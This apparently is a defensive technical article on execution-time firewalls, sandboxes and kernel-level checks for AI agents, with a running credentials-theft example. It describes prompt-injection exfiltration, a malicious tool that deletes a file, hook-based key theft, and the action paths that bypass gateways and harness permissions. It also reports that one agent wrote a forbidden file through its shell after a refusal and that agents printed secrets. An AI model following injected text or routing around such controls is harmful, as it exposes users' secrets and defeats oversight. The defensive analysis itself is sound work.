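# Software firewalls at code execution time for AI models and the code they produce

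## What an execution-time firewall guards and where it sits

An execution-time firewall is software that allows, blocks or limits a program's actions as they happen, such as opening files, starting other programs and making network connections. The name is descriptive, not a standard term. Engineers mostly speak of sandboxing, runtime enforcement or system-call mediation, and "firewall" is borrowed from the network firewall, which filters traffic between machines. Such controls are decades older than language models. They matter for AI because models now write programs, and agents (systems in which a model carries out a task through a series of actions) run them on working machines, often before anyone has read them. This code can be AI-generated, meaning that a model writes a program and someone runs it immediately or later, or AI-driven, meaning that an agent issues and runs commands and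 scripts while doing a task.

### From text to effect

A language model produces text, so a command it writes, such as one to delete a folder, has no effect until another program runs it. In an agent, that program is the harness, which *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) defines as the software layer between the model and the environment where commands run. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites Anthropic's description of its own coding agent, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. OpenAI describes the same division of labour in its service, where the model proposes one or more shell commands, an orchestrating program runs them and returns the output, and the loop repeats until the task is complete.

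Suppose a user asks an agent on an office laptop to summarise a spreadsheet of quarterly sales, `q3.xlsx`, which sits in a folder called `sales`. Elsewhere in the same user's home directory lies a credentials file with the keys to the company's cloud account. The task has nothing to do with that file. The work then goes like this:

1. The model returns text that contains a short Python script and the command `python summarise.py`.
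2. The harness saves the script and passes the command to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands.
3. The shell starts the Python interpreter as a new process, meaning a running program with its own memory.
4. The script reaches the line that opens `q3.xlsx`. A process cannot touch the disk itself, so it makes a system call, a request to the kernel to open the file.
5. The kernel checks the request, opens the file and returns a handle through which the process reads the figures. More system calls write the summary to a new file.

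The kernel is the core of the operating system, and it alone controls files, processes and devices. The processor enforces this by running kernel code in a privileged mode, with access to all memory and every device, and all other code in an unprivileged mode, in which an attempt to address the disk directly fails. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) bases its defence for coding agents on this restriction, because a tool cannot read or write a file, send a network request or manage another process without system calls, which are requests to the kernel. Its checker checked about 28,000 requests on average while an agent worked on a single software issue.

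The kernel's ordinary check in step 5 is coarse. It compares the file's permissions with the identity of the user who started the process. The script runs as the laptop's owner, who may read the credentials file, so the script could read that file as easily as the spreadsheet. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, observe that whatever a model outputs runs with the full authority of the host user, and they liken this to ring 0, the processor's most privileged mode. This is an analogy, since the script still runs unprivileged and needs the kernel. But while the operating system separates one user from another, it doesn't give lower privileges to a script that a model wrote a second ago, possibly under the influence of a web page it had just fetched. An execution-time firewall adds a rule that this process may read the `sales` folder and none of the owner's other files.

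### Where a check can sit

An enforcement point is a place where a control checks the actions that pass through it, and coverage is the share of possible action paths that pass through at least one. The spreadsheet job has several possible enforcement points. The harness can inspect the command before it reaches the shell, a restricted interpreter can refuse certain Python operations, and the kernel can refuse a system call. The whole job can also run inside a virtual machine, which acts as a separate computer.

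Checks near the model have more context but less coverage. A harness has access to the user's request and the model's stated reason, but a one-line command can set off thousands of actions that never appear in its text. One of Joos and Pradel's attacks uses a tool called `validate_patch`, which performs the advertised validation and then silently deletes the file that holds the system's group passwords. The tool call and its output look harmless, and the deletion is visible only in the system call.

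Li and colleagues tested three command-line agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI's file tool refuses to write outside the working folder, but this check does not cover shell commands. With permission prompts bypassed, a shell command reached the same forbidden path under all three agents, and in all five runs with a real model, Gemini CLI's agent wrote the file through its shell, four times after the file tool had refused.

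Even a kernel-level check covers only what its designers route through it. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, permission rules run inside the Claude Code process and decide whether each tool can start. The kernel enforces the sandbox rules, which limit what shell commands and everything they launch can reach. The sandbox does not cover Claude Code's built-in file reader, so an administrator who wants to protect the credentials file needs both a permission rule and a sandbox rule.

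Timing matters as much as position. Joos and Pradel compared their system with AgentSentinel, an earlier defence that watches events while a tool runs and kills the process if one looks dangerous. In 24 of 340 attacks, the full damage occurred even though AgentSentinel killed the process, because a single system call is enough to delete a file. A control that decides whether to allow a call before the kernel executes it avoids this problem.

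### What there is to protect

The most obvious asset to protect is the host, meaning the machine, its files and whatever its network connections lead to. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox by default lets a command write only to the working directory but read almost the entire computer. Under that default, the spreadsheet script could not overwrite the credentials file, but it could read it unless someone had added the file's location to the denied list. Whether the script could then send the credentials out would depend on the network rules. In one of Joos and Pradel's data-theft attacks, their checker let the code read a system configuration file in three of four variants, on the reasoning that reading alone does no harm, but blocked it from sending the contents out in all four.

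The model itself is also worth guarding, including its weights (the numbers that training produced, stored in large files), the serving process that loads them and answers requests, and the keys (secret strings that authorise use of the service). On the office laptop only a key is at stake, since the weights sit in a provider's data centre. A company that runs its own model has all three on machines it must defend. Keys are often kept in environment variables, and Li and colleagues found that under every harness they tested, one process could read another's variables if both belonged to the same user. When they asked the agents to read out such a secret, Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five runs and Claude Code's in four of five. Gemini CLI's agent masked it every time, but that was the model's behaviour, not a barrier in the harness.

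The firewall also guards code that the model writes and people go on using. An application that an agent wrote needs protection while it serves customers, like any other application.

An execution-time firewall applies rules about files, processes and connections, so it does not check an agent's text answers. It cannot detect that an agent told the user sales rose when they fell. It also cannot detect that a script adds up the wrong column, because the script makes the same system calls as one that adds up the right column.

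### Two threats

Code can do harm when it runs, whether it is hostile or only mistaken. In an attack known as prompt injection, an attacker might hide a sentence in a cell of `q3.xlsx` telling the agent to upload the credentials file, and the model might follow it. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites a catalogued software vulnerability, CVE-2024-5565, as a real case in which AI-generated code opened the way to running arbitrary commands. The paper also notes that an unclear or badly worded request can lead an agent into dangerous actions with no adversary present. For example, an agent told to "tidy up when you're done" might delete the folder. An execution-time firewall stops a malicious deletion and an accidental one with the same rule, because both use the same system call. This is an advantage over any defence that has to recognise malice.

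Code can also work as intended and still contain a security flaw. Suppose the sales manager asks the agent for a web page where colleagues can look up figures by region. The agent writes one that pastes whatever the visitor types straight into a database query. The page works and passes a quick review. Months later, when the agent is no longer running, an outsider types a fragment of query language into the region box and gets the whole customer table back. A list of permitted files and connections would not stop this theft, because the application opened no forbidden file and contacted only its own database, as usual. Defences against this threat have to inspect the data moving inside the application. Runtime application self-protection (RASP), a set of checks built into the running program, tries to do this.

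### The reference monitor

The standard for judging such controls dates from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which the US Air Force commissioned to find out how people with different security clearances could safely share one machine. The study observed that security had until then meant keeping outsiders away from the computer, but that does nothing against a malicious user who already has legitimate access and can write programs. The defence therefore had to sit in whatever controls the execution of arbitrary programs, and it had to limit each program to the references authorised for the user on whose behalf it runs. An agent's script is in much the same position as the malicious user, because it is a program already inside the system.

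Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, the idea that a system checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what it may do. One can picture the list as a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and "read", "write" or "execute" in the cells. In the companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson describes the mechanism that implements the idea as "a device to provide containment of programs in execution". It has to meet three requirements:

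- **Always invoked.** If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard.
- **Tamper-proof.** A program that can alter the check can remove it.
- **Small enough to verify.** People must be able to analyse and test the mechanism completely, since otherwise nobody knows whether it works in every case.

Anderson checked a commercial system of the day, Honeywell's GCOS III, against the requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the operating system ran on the user's behalf with that check switched off, which violated the requirement that the check always be invoked. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, it was far too big, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and testers had already broken into it several times. Anderson also said he was assuming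 that the system has identified its users correctly, that the premises and communication lines are secure, and that the hardware works.

Li and colleagues grade current agent defences against the three requirements. A rule in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model, fails all three. The model may not follow a rule such as "stay in the `sales` folder". Text from a hostile spreadsheet enters through the same input as the rule and can override it. Nobody can prove how a neural network will respond to the rule or to the hostile text. They judge that hooks, which are small programs that intercept tool calls outside the model, meet the first two requirements and partly meet the third, and that a sandbox on the host meets all three.

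That last grade is generous, because Li and colleagues count a defence as verifiable if someone can check its policy, the written rules on what it allows, in advance, and a short list of folders passes easily. Anderson also required that people be able to verify the mechanism. A sandbox that relies on the Linux kernel depends on tens of millions of lines of source code, far beyond the size Anderson rejected. Joos and Pradel's system follows the reference-monitor pattern by intercepting calls before they take effect, but it sends the few cases its fixed rules and stored decisions do not settle to a language model, whose judgement nobody can verify in Anderson's sense. Hardly any deployed design satisfies the third requirement as written, so it is more useful for ranking designs than for passing or failing them.

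### What "AI firewall" usually means

Unlike an execution-time firewall, most products sold as AI firewalls filter what people type to a model and what it answers. In *Cloudflare announces Firewall for AI*, Molteni describes the company's product as a type of web application firewall (WAF), which inspects requests before they reach a web application. The product is designed to score each prompt from 1 to 99, with 1 being the most likely to be an injection attempt, and to scan answers for data such as credit card numbers and secret keys. Such a filter could inspect the text of the spreadsheet script as it leaves the model, but not what the script does when it runs on the laptop.

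*Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*, by Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues at the security vendor Neural Trust (2026), proposes a single product that would intercept an agent's tool calls as well as its prompts and answers. That would move enforcement closer to where the code runs. The product would check the command `python summarise.py`, but the sandbox that executes the command would be outside the product's boundary.

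Research has also focused more on prompts. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. They found that 66% dealt mainly with input-side weaknesses, such as prompt injection, while only 4.7% dealt with the layer where agents act.

Joos and Pradel used 340 attacks on a coding agent to measure how much the position of the check matters. Without a defence, 99.41% of the attacks succeeded. This fell to 84.12% when Llama Guard 4, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, read the initial prompt, and to 10.59% with their own system-call checks. The prompt filter did best against attacks in the prompt, cutting their success rate from 97.65% to 50.59%, but it stopped none of the attacks hidden inside a malicious tool. The study covers one agent and one off-the-shelf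 filter, and Joos and Pradel were testing their own system. A better filter would presumably catch more injected prompts, but it still could not catch the malicious tool, because the tool's hidden behaviour is not in the text the filter reads. System-call checks would in turn miss a chatbot that prints a customer's phone number in its answer, because doing so makes no forbidden system call.

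## What a network firewall sees and what an execution-time control sees

Most organisations that let agents run code already have a network firewall, but it can base its decisions only on traffic. An execution-time control can use the command, process and file behind that traffic.

### Packet filters, WAFs and agent gateways

Data crosses a network in packets, each with a header that works like the address on an envelope. A packet filter, the most basic firewall, compares the header with a list of rules and ignores the contents. The rules can refer to the source and destination addresses, the protocol, the direction and sometimes the port, a number that usually identifies the service at the receiving end, according to 2009 guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency. A stateful firewall also keeps a table of open connections, so it can reject a packet marked as part of a connection that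 nobody opened. Neither can identify which program on the laptop sent a packet, because the header does not include that information.

A firewall can also run on the machine it protects, and NIST notes that such a host-based firewall can often apply rules per application. These rules are of limited help with AI-generated code because Python scripts on the laptop typically share an interpreter. A rule that lets Python reach the internet therefore lets every script reach it.

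NIST recommends blocking all inbound and outbound traffic that the organisation's policy does not expressly permit. Filtering outbound traffic, or egress filtering, matters most here because hostile code on the laptop has to send stolen data out. But a firewall at the edge of the company's network covers only traffic that crosses the edge. Radack (2009) pointed out in *Protecting Information Systems with Firewalls* that attacks from one internal machine on another often do not pass through it.

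Vendrell Farreny and colleagues describe a WAF as checking the headers and structure of each incoming web request separately and looking for signatures of known attacks. A WAF could catch the visitor who types database commands into the sales team's lookup page, while RASP would inspect the resulting query inside the application. A WAF doesn't help with the spreadsheet script, because the script sends requests but doesn't receive any.

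An agent gateway is a proxy that relays requests between the harness and its tool servers. These servers are separate programs that offer the agent actions such as searching a database, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for such calls. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) notes that every call and result reaches the gateway as a structured message, whatever framework the agent uses. The gateway could therefore refuse a call to the `read_file` tool with the argument `/data/r.txt` because this agent may not read that folder. A packet filter handling the same call could check little more than the tool server's address.

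*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* lists two other places to intercept an agent's action and states that there are exactly three in total. One is a hook inside the harness. The other is a proxy on the connection to the model provider, which has to reconstruct tool calls from raw traffic and may not be able to tell which of several agents made them. The list leaves out the operating system, which is a serious omission because a script can open a file and then a network connection through system calls, without making any tool calls.

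### The theft of a credentials file

Suppose the sentence hidden in `q3.xlsx` works, and the model writes a version of `summarise.py` that totals the sales and also uploads the credentials file to an attacker's account on a code-hosting site. The firewall allows connections to that site because the company's developers use it every day.

On the network, the theft looks like any other connection from the laptop to a permitted host on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. The encryption protocol, TLS, hides the contents of the upload. TLS 1.3 still leaves the site's name readable in the opening message, so a firewall along the way can check it against an allowlist. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, published in March 2026 by the internet's standards body, the IETF, lets a program hide the name too by encrypting the opening message with a key that belongs to the server. Even a readable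 name wouldn't expose this theft, because the site is on the allowlist. The firewall can still see the time and size of the upload, but a credentials file is smaller than many ordinary code uploads.

An agent gateway receives nothing, because the script opens its own connection instead of calling a tool server. The harness receives only `python summarise.py`, which looks exactly like the command the task calls for.

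The revealing steps pass through the laptop's kernel. A process started by the agent's shell opens `q3.xlsx` and the credentials file, then connects to an outside address. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built ActPlane, a policy engine that can act on this sequence. It labels any process that reads a secret file, and a rule can forbid labelled processes to connect to outside addresses. The label also spreads to files the process writes and programs it starts, so the script cannot escape the rule by copying the keys to a temporary file for a second program to send.

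Reading a secret and then opening a connection does not prove theft. A deployment tool may read the same credentials and connect to the cloud provider as part of its normal work. ActPlane does not examine file contents, so it cannot determine whether the data sent out included the keys. For such a tool, the rule has to list the destinations where the keys may go. The spreadsheet job needs no keys, so a simpler rule can block the job from reading them.

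A network control can recover some of the missing evidence by decrypting the traffic. NIST's guidelines describe gateways that hold one connection to the sender and another to the destination, and that decrypt, examine and re-encrypt the traffic between them. Claude Code's sandbox also sends traffic through a proxy, but Anthropic says that by default this proxy checks only the hostname the program supplies. Anthropic warns that permitting a broad domain such as github.com can create a way to send out stolen data. It also warns of domain fronting, in which a program connects under a permitted hostname but addresses its encrypted request to a different host.

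Decrypting traffic exposes domain fronting but does not reliably expose keys that the script scrambled before sending. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that decrypts an agent's web traffic at the edge of a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. They acknowledge that the monitor cannot trace a value the agent deliberately encodes.

### Which actions reach a check

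*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, November 2026) measures how many of an agent's actions a control checks, and verifies the control's own record against one kept by the kernel. It lists 15 paths through which a model's decision can take effect, then sorts the positions of existing products into eight placements, from no control to the kernel.

The table shows four placements. The outcome for each path and placement is derived from the design. A path is *checked* if it crosses an enforcement point, *prevented* if a mechanism outside the policy, such as a network filter, blocks it, and *bypassed* if neither happens. Some outcomes depend on how the deployment is set up. "Forced egress" means the environment blocks direct connections to the outside.

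| Action path | Plain gateway | Gateway for all tool servers, with forced egress | Harness permissions | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that works only in the harness's memory | bypassed | bypassed | checked | bypassed |
| File or network operation by the harness process itself | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Shell or other program that the harness starts | bypassed | bypassed | checked | checked |
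| Background process that outlives its tool call | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Direct network connection | bypassed | prevented | bypassed | checked |
| Request through a local helper service | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Tool-server call over HTTP | checked | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool-server call through input and output pipes | bypassed | checked | checked | checked |
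| Tool-server call over another local channel | bypassed | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Task for a sub-agent | depends | depends | depends | checked |
| Job left with a scheduler or background service | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | depends |
| Effect of model output without a tool call | bypassed | depends | bypassed | checked |
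| Request to a tool server that is not a tool call | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |

A plain gateway unconditionally checks one path, the harness's permission system checks five, and the kernel position checks 13. The other four placements differ little from these. Having no control leaves every path unchecked. Adding forced egress to a plain gateway prevents direct connections and may catch the effects of model output that involve a direct connection. A policy engine inside the harness has the same outcomes as the permission system alone, and so does the permission system with a gateway in front. The result for this combination seems too pessimistic, since a gateway alone can sometimes check two of the paths that the combination supposedly misses.

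Five paths bypass every control placed below the kernel: the harness process's own operations, local helper services, schedulers, background processes, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. Adding more gateways or harness rules leaves these paths unchecked.

The first of the five paths is open to question. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's built-in file tools as an example of operations by the harness process, yet Anthropic's documentation says permission rules apply to those tools before they run. Both can be true if the harness approves the tool call and nothing then checks the file operation. Even so, an administrator would have some control through the permission rules, and the table does not show this. The list of paths came from discussions between the researchers and two AI models, and it may be incomplete.

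To test the derived outcomes, Toyoda and colleagues built all eight placements and ran the same 15 actions through each. A program replayed the actions, so no model took part and every run was the same. Tracee, an independent kernel sensor, recorded what happened on the machine, and the framework checked each control's log against that record. If a control logged a refusal, the kernel record had to show no sign of the action.

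Before each run, the framework sent one action that the loaded policy had to refuse. It started the run only if the control refused the action and logged the refusal. Without this check, a control that had started but was not yet enforcing anything would seem to miss actions that it normally checks. The same precaution makes sense in ordinary use. According to Anthropic's documentation, if Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default.

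Seven of the 15 test actions were tool calls, and the other eight were direct actions, such as writing a file, starting a process, reading a credential and using the network. The plain gateway, part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, logged decisions only for tool calls over HTTP. Forced egress also stopped both direct network actions, as the kernel record confirmed. The harness's permission system checked tool calls over both HTTP and pipes, but even with a gateway in front of it, all eight direct actions took effect unchecked.

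ActPlane, the one kernel-level product in the study, produced almost the reverse result. It checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and killing the new process started by the seventh. It missed the other eight, which were all seven tool calls and one message sent over UDP, a protocol for sending data without first setting up a connection. A kernel-level product checks only the kinds of event for which its developers have installed hooks, pieces of code that run when the event occurs. ActPlane has a documented gap at that UDP operation. The tested version loaded on only one of the three kernel versions the researchers tried.

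The measured workload used only four of the table's 15 paths: tool calls over HTTP, tool calls through pipes, operations by the harness process and direct connections. The outcomes for the other 11 come from analysis of the designs. "Checked" means only that an action crossed an enforcement point, whether or not the control then made the right decision, so a gateway whose policy allowed everything would get the same coverage score as a strict one.

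### Coverage against meaning

A control in the kernel covers the most paths but has the least information about each action. When an agent reads a file through a tool, the harness has the tool's name, its arguments and the session the model's request came from. A kernel hook has the file's path, the process and that process's parent. It may also pick up events from unrelated programs on the machine. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) illustrates the difference with a web browser. The kernel can limit which files the browser writes, but the browser has to control which cookies go to which website, because cookies have no meaning at the kernel's level.

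Zheng and colleagues measured how much this limits the kernel. They extracted 1,361 rules from the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. About 45% of the rules concerned actions that kernel hooks can match, such as a single command or a sequence like running the tests before saving a set of code changes. Kernel hooks of this kind could not enforce the 38% that depended on the contents of files or the 17% that depended on the model's reasoning or writing style.

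On the rules it could enforce, ActPlane detected 77% of 114 test violations, while three controls that worked on tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. All four did about equally well when the agent broke a rule directly. The difference came mainly when the forbidden action happened inside a script or behind a harmless-looking command, and the tool-call controls caught almost nothing behind harmless-looking commands. ActPlane also wrongly intervened in 18 of 76 legitimate cases, mostly because a model had translated the written rule too broadly. Zheng and colleagues were testing their own system, but the pattern agrees with what Toyoda and colleagues found about tool-call checks.

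The lack of context also causes trouble after a refusal, because the kernel normally gives the agent only a permission error. The agent went on to comply in 31% of the violations ActPlane detected when ActPlane gave no explanation, compared with 98% when it named the rule and said how to satisfy it.

Several systems try to combine the two kinds of evidence. *AgentSight* (2025) records the model's messages in readable form alongside the system calls that follow, and matches the two by process ancestry, timing and shared details such as filenames. This matching can fail when the effect comes much later. *AgentLoupe* (2026) gives the example of a compromised agent that installs an hourly job, which a scheduler then starts on its own. AgentLoupe therefore creates a label in the kernel when it captures the model's message, and the label travels with the files and other resources the agent touches.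 Both tools produce records for people to study but do not block actions.

The system-call checker that Joos and Pradel built uses context to decide whether to block a call. When a tool starts, the harness gives the checker the tool's description and the model's stated reason for calling it. In hard cases, a language model uses this context to judge how necessary a system call is for the task and how safe it is. The less necessary the call seems, the higher the judging model's confidence in its safety must be.

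### What the network boundary still does better

An attacker who takes over the host's kernel can switch off any control inside it. Zheng and colleagues say ActPlane does not protect against this attack. A firewall on a separate machine keeps working and refuses connections to unlisted addresses, whether they come from the spreadsheet script, a program the agent left running last week or the compromised kernel itself.

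With forced egress, an administrator removes every route to the outside except one through a proxy, so direct connections fail whatever the process does. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox runs commands in a separate network environment with no connection to the user's network. Docker's sandbox for agents blocks raw TCP and UDP connections to outside services, so traffic can leave only through an HTTP proxy. Neither sandbox has to identify a connection's purpose to block it. In the guardscope tests, forced egress stopped the UDP message that ActPlane missed.

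Forcing traffic through a proxy also breaks some legitimate programs. According to Anthropic, most database drivers and plain `ssh`, a tool for logging in to other machines, ignore the proxy settings, so they can't connect even to permitted hosts. If the spreadsheet job also had to query a sales database, someone might have to run the query outside the sandbox, with the user's full access.

Which attacks a firewall can stop depends on where it runs and which processes it covers. Claude Code's proxy runs on the same laptop as the agent, so it can contain a hostile script but can't protect against a compromised kernel. GitHub's firewall for its Copilot agent applies only to processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, not to MCP servers or the steps that set up the agent's environment. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

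KAIROS applies an outside boundary to files as well as network traffic. Hempel and colleagues distinguish confinement (nothing leaves the microVM except through the monitor) from authorisation (the monitor lets out only what it should). Confinement holds even if everything inside is hostile, provided that the virtual machine and the host are sound. Authorisation isn't guaranteed in the same way, because the monitor still has to judge what the agent is trying to do.

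KAIROS holds back doubtful actions while the agent continues, and a language model or a person then decides whether to release them. On AgentDojo, a set of prompt-injection tests, it reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks. A strict version that refused every action not approved under its written policy gave about the same protection, but the agent completed only 42.7% of the tasks.

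A network boundary cannot stop damage that stays on the machine, such as the script deleting the `sales` folder. Forced egress also does not stop the upload to the approved code-hosting site. Anthropic warns that any setup that allows outgoing traffic can leak data the agent can read.

### Choosing a combination

The choice depends first on what the agent can do. An agent that can only call remote tool servers has few of the 15 paths open to it. A gateway with forced egress may be enough for that agent, because the gateway checks the arguments of each call and the egress block stops connections that would bypass the gateway. If an agent can use a shell or run its own scripts, a single command can open many of the other paths, and a gateway no longer covers most of what the agent does.

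For that kind of agent, the guardscope measurements support combining three controls. The harness's permission system checked the seven tool calls, ActPlane checked seven of the eight direct actions, and forced egress blocked the remaining one. Together they would have checked or blocked all 15 test actions, although Toyoda and colleagues did not test the combination.

On the office laptop, a kernel-enforced sandbox rule and a matching permission rule should prevent both the agent's commands and the harness's file tools from accessing the credentials file, which stops the theft before the network is involved. Forced egress should then restrict connections to a short allowlist. That list can exclude the code-hosting site for this task, even if developers need the site for their own work, because summarising a spreadsheet requires no outside code.

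An organisation that runs code from unknown sources should also plan for the host being compromised, and put the egress block on another machine or at least outside the virtual machine. Some rules concern purpose, such as letting the agent email its summary only to the sales team. The recipient's name isn't directly available to the kernel, so the harness or gateway should check it in the arguments of the tool call. The administrator then has to block direct connections to mail servers, or a script could send the message without calling the tool.

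## Writing the rules: what the code may touch

Before an execution-time firewall can enforce anything, someone has to write its policy. The usual guide is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 and which says that each program should have only the access its task requires. The rules have to be detailed enough to express that minimum, but Schneider (2000) observes in *Enforceable Security Policies* that rules written only in terms of files and other operating-system objects often just approximate what the administrator wants.

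### From the task to the policy

Writing a policy takes four steps: list what the task needs, refuse everything else, run the code in an observe-only mode that logs violations without blocking them, and then switch on enforcement. The list should come from the user's request and not from the script, because a model that has read a hostile spreadsheet may already have written the theft into the script. The request to summarise `q3.xlsx` calls for reading one file, writing another and running Python. A full policy for it might look like this, with illustrative limits:

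| Resource | Allowed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Readable paths | `sales/q3.xlsx`, `summarise.py`, the Python installation and the system files it loads | The script cannot open the credentials file |
| Writable paths | A new folder, `sales/out`, and an empty temporary folder | The script cannot change or delete the original spreadsheet |
| Programs | The Python interpreter | The script cannot start a shell or any other tool |
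| Network | Nothing, including services on the same laptop | The script cannot send data out, even through a local helper |
| Secrets | No keys, and only three environment variables: the program search path, the language setting and the location of the temporary folder | The script inherits no keys from the harness |
| Memory | 1 gigabyte | A runaway script cannot freeze the laptop |
| Time | 60 seconds | An endless loop stops |

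The first draft of the rules will probably contain mistakes, because programs open files that nobody thinks of. Suppose the observe-only log shows three violations: Python read the time-zone data, the spreadsheet library tried to write a cache in the home directory, and the same library checked online for a newer version. The administrator adds the time-zone data to the readable paths and moves the cache to the temporary folder, but doesn't allow the update check, because the summary comes out correctly without it.

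Observe-only mode blocks nothing, so the test should run on a copy of the data, with fake keys and no internet access. It should also use a spreadsheet that the administrator trusts. If a hidden instruction in the spreadsheet makes the script read the credentials file, and the administrator copies the log straight into the allowlist, the finished policy will allow the script to read that file.

An AI model may write a different script for the same request next quarter, perhaps with another library that reads other files. The administrator should therefore observe several scripts written for that request and keep a permission only if the task gives a reason for it.

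### Why lists of forbidden commands fail

A denylist of dangerous commands, such as `rm`, which deletes files, and `curl`, which transfers data over a network, fails because code can express the same action in many ways. A Python script can delete a spreadsheet by calling `os.remove`, overwrite it with empty content, or move another file on top of it, all without `rm`. If a filter searches the script for `os.remove`, the script can assemble that name from two halves while it runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of detecting file deletion by searching the code for commands such as `os.system("rm")`, which would miss all of these variants.

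Rules about copying files have the same problem. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) used Dogwood, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, to write a rule for a general shell tool. To catch an earlier copy of a confidential file, the rule had to include the exact `cp` command that made it. It would miss a copy that an agent made by printing the file with `cat` and redirecting the output to a new file.

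With an allowlist, the rule's author doesn't have to imagine every method a script might use, because the firewall refuses any write outside the two permitted folders. But the list has to name effects rather than commands, since a list that permits `python` permits everything Python can do. The firewall must also recognise each effect in all its forms. Schneider notes that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of sending covers every method the system offers, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

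Refusal by default suits narrow jobs like the spreadsheet summary, but nobody can list in advance everything that an agent administering servers will need to do. Sistla and colleagues tested their system with a policy that allows any action no rule covers and protects system files by listing them. The agent can therefore change a valuable file that nobody listed or labelled.

### What a monitor can enforce in principle

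An execution-time firewall cannot enforce some rules, even if it checks every action. Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done with other data. Schneider showed that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "nothing bad happens".

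The proof treats a run as a sequence of steps, σ, and a policy as a test on the set of all runs that a program can produce. The way the monitor works imposes three conditions:

- **Each run counts separately.** The monitor sees one run at a time, so a set of runs must pass exactly when every run in it passes some test P.
- **Nothing later repairs a violation.** The program may stop at any moment, so if a run has failed P, every continuation of it must fail too.
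- **Violations happen at a definite point.** The monitor has to step in at some moment, so a run that fails P must already fail after a finite number of steps.

Together these conditions define a safety property: if P(σ) is false, then σ has a finite beginning σ′ such that P(τ) is false for every run τ that starts with σ′. A ban on opening the credentials file is a safety property because opening the file is a single step that nothing later can undo.

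A monitor cannot enforce a rule that the script must eventually write its summary. However long the script has run, it might still write the summary, so there is never a point when the rule is definitely broken. Halting the script would only prevent it from writing the summary.

Adding a deadline does not solve this. "The summary is ready within 60 seconds" is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it, because it can stop the script but cannot stop time from passing. Schneider uses a similar case to show that being a safety property is necessary but not sufficient for a policy to be enforceable. The time limit in the spreadsheet policy is enforceable because the firewall only has to stop the script.

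A monitor cannot enforce information-flow rules exactly, for a different reason. These rules limit what an observer could infer about a secret from the program's behaviour. Suppose the script reads the cloud key and then writes a summary of 2,100 bytes. That size reveals something about the key only if a different key would have produced a different size, which a monitor cannot determine from a single run. It can prevent the leak only by enforcing a stricter rule, which also blocks some harmless runs.

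One such rule forbids sending anything after reading a file, which Schneider draws as a machine with two states. On the laptop, it could forbid network use after reading a secret:

```
  +---------+    reads a secret    +-------------+
  |  CLEAN  | -------------------> | SECRET READ |
  +---------+                      +-------------+
  any other action:                network use: refuse
  allow, stay in CLEAN             anything else: allow,
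                                   stay in SECRET READ
```

The rule allows a script to fetch exchange rates and then read the credentials file. If the script reads the file first, the machine moves to the right-hand state, and the firewall refuses the connection. The monitor has to remember only whether the script has read the file. Like ActPlane's similar rule, this one refuses some harmless connections.

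Schneider notes that a program running under several monitors can do only what all of them allow. An administrator can therefore write separate rules for files, network and time, and enforce them in different places.

### Altering actions instead of halting

A monitor can enforce more policies if it may change what the program does. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) compares a truncation automaton, which can only accept an action or halt the program, with an edit automaton, which can also suppress actions and insert others. The paper requires a monitor to be sound (everything it lets out obeys the policy) and transparent (it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the policy).

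Suppose the policy is that a run must never leave a half-written summary behind, and the script writes the summary in ten pieces. The run violates the policy from the first piece until the tenth is written. A halting monitor must either refuse the first piece, which prevents every summary, or allow it and risk a crash halfway through. An edit automaton can hold back the first nine pieces and write all ten when the last one arrives.

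Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce every safety property except a trivial one that every run violates. Edit automata can also enforce some properties that require something good to happen, and some that combine the two types. But an edit automaton monitors only one run, so it cannot check information flow either.

Hempel and colleagues' microVM monitor, KAIROS, applies the idea to agents. In one of their examples, a hostile web guide leads an agent to install a hook, a script that runs automatically when the agent saves a set of code changes. The policy cannot determine whether the hook is legitimate, so KAIROS puts it in a copy of the files that only the agent sees. When the agent saves its changes, the hook runs and tries to upload a private key. KAIROS blocks the upload, and the reviewing model discards the hook because of the attempt.

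The monitor adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request. KAIROS can delay only while the agent can carry on without a real answer. If the agent needs the contents of a web page, KAIROS has to decide before it sends the request.

### Rules about tool calls

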